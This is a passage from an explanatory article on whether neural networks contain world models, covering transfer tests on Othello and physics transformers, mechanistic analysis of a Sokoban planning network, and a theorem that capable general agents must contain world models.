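Here $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the network's outputs for two sequences. The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A network that produced the same output for every sequence would have a perfect $R$ but a very poor $D$.

On the line of five positions, an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, and a transformer 0.48 and 0.68. In Othello, a transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves therefore did not make the transformer more likely to use the state of the board when it learned something new.

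The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

The same happened in physics. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. For a simpler model given the true masses, distances and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

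These results do not contradict the edits to Othello-GPT. Further training on 100 examples can use any feature that fits them, so poor transfer shows that the new learning did not build on a representation of the board, not that the network lacks one. A network can also group states by their legal moves and still have a detailed map. In the random-walk taxi network, intersections with the same legal moves had similar patterns, but the patterns still identified almost every intersection. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this grouping is useful, because a network that confuses two such intersections will often still make a legal move.

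### From a tuning map to a mechanism

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards. The network is a type of LSTM whose hidden state has the same layout as the board, with 32 values per square in each of three layers.

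For each square, the researchers decoded the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed a plan. The decoded plan became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, so the network was still improving the plan during the wait.

One experiment tested whether the plan guides the agent, using 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The hidden state was then edited to remove the short route from the plan and start the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99% of levels, compared with 28 to 34% for random edits of similar size. For boxes, the edits worked in 56 to 81% of levels, compared with 4 to 32% for random edits.

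Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found, without using a decoder, the plan in a similar network. The hidden state has 96 channels, each holding one value per square. A typical channel is active on the squares where the agent will later push a box to the right. The channel is much like a place field, except that it responds to a future action instead of the present position.

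A tuning map would stop at this description. Taufeeque and colleagues went on to examine the weights between channels and explain how a plan forms:

1. The input activates channels next to the boxes and targets.
2. Recurrent weights extend this activity one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls add negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it.
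4. When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

This account supports predictions that a tuning map does not. If step 4 is correct, cutting the connections between two competing directions should leave both routes active, and it did. If step 2 is correct, stronger extending weights should support longer plans. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 allowed a network trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 level. The activity maps would not have shown which weights to change. This result comes from one level, so it does not give a success rate.

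Removal tests also supported the channel labels. Erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that carry the plan reduced the share of solved puzzles by 58%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 11%, while erasing the same number of plan channels, chosen at random, reduced it by 41%. Directly editing the agent-movement channels changed the agent's next action 53% of the time, while edits along a decoder's directions changed it 21% of the time. The researchers suggest that the decoder also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan. Emneby and colleagues found a similar problem with the beliefs they decoded from a transformer.

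A comparable account of Kanitscheider and Fiete's LSTM would identify the weights that shift activity from one place-like unit to the next as the rat moves, and the weights that correct this activity after the rat touches a wall. This would be harder than in Sokoban, where the architecture assigns each value to a square, because the LSTM's 256 units have no spatial layout.

### Whether capable agents must contain a model

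The studies so far searched individual networks for a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain one. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

Their proof shows how to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door ten times, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The robot's first action selects one of two goals: opening the door at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. With $k = 6$, the second goal is more likely to succeed (65%), but with $k = 7$ the first is (62%). A capable robot therefore switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ goes from 6 to 7, which reveals that the probability is roughly 0.6 to 0.7. More pushes give a finer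 estimate.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules do not change, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent observes the state fully. The agent's choices must not be random. For every goal made of up to $n$ successive steps, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The error of the extracted probability $\hat P$ then satisfies

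$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed one that makes the best choice whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer the probabilities from its choices.

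Real agents fail at some goals completely, which violates the assumption about success. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers could still extract an accurate model from such agents, as long as the agents did well on average on long sequences of goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe their environment, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Such agents are closer to a rat that can only feel walls, but their goals are still defined by true states rather than observations. The theorem therefore holds even if every state looks the same. In that case, the best agent compares the odds once, commits to a goal and then moves at random, and it may never detect that it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that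 if goals are defined only by observations, an agent can be optimal without any knowledge of the hidden states.

The theorem does not apply to Kanitscheider and Fiete's network, because that network outputs positions and does not choose actions. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that a model exists, but not whether a researcher could find it in the agent's activity. For example, an agent could be a huge table listing the right first action for every goal. A researcher could calculate the door's probability from the point where the entries switch, but no entry would represent it. Richens and colleagues accept that their result does not show how an agent uses its model, such as whether it plans with it.

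### When nobody knows the variables

To extract a model from choices, researchers also need a list of the environment's states and actions so that they can state the goals. Similarly, a decoder needs a variable to predict, and the compression and transfer tests need a rule for deciding when two sequences lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues name the need for this rule as a limitation of their transfer test.

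Negative results are hard to interpret because researchers must choose which variable to decode. If a decoder fails, the network may lack the information, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong variable, as happened with the colours of the Othello discs. Positive results are more reliable when an edit to the network produces the predicted behaviour, but a closely related variable might predict the same behaviour. Testing both variables in cases where they differ can separate them. For example, two Othello boards with different discs but the same legal moves distinguish a model of the board from a list of legal moves.

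Some methods look for variables that researchers haven't named in advance. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, learns to express a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means and test whether the network uses it. This can be difficult even when the world is fully known. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

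Most precautions from the navigation studies still apply once researchers have a candidate variable, but researchers can't use any of them to find that candidate or to show that a list of candidates is complete.

A network can encode the right variable without always using it. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Lepori and colleagues that language models sometimes fail to use representations they have formed from their input text. They therefore propose measuring separate abilities instead of asking whether a network has a world model. One of their taxi networks could identify the goal's direction and the legal moves before it could locate itself precisely. The networks trained on shortest routes could also identify the goal's direction, although most of their intersections could not be decoded reliably.
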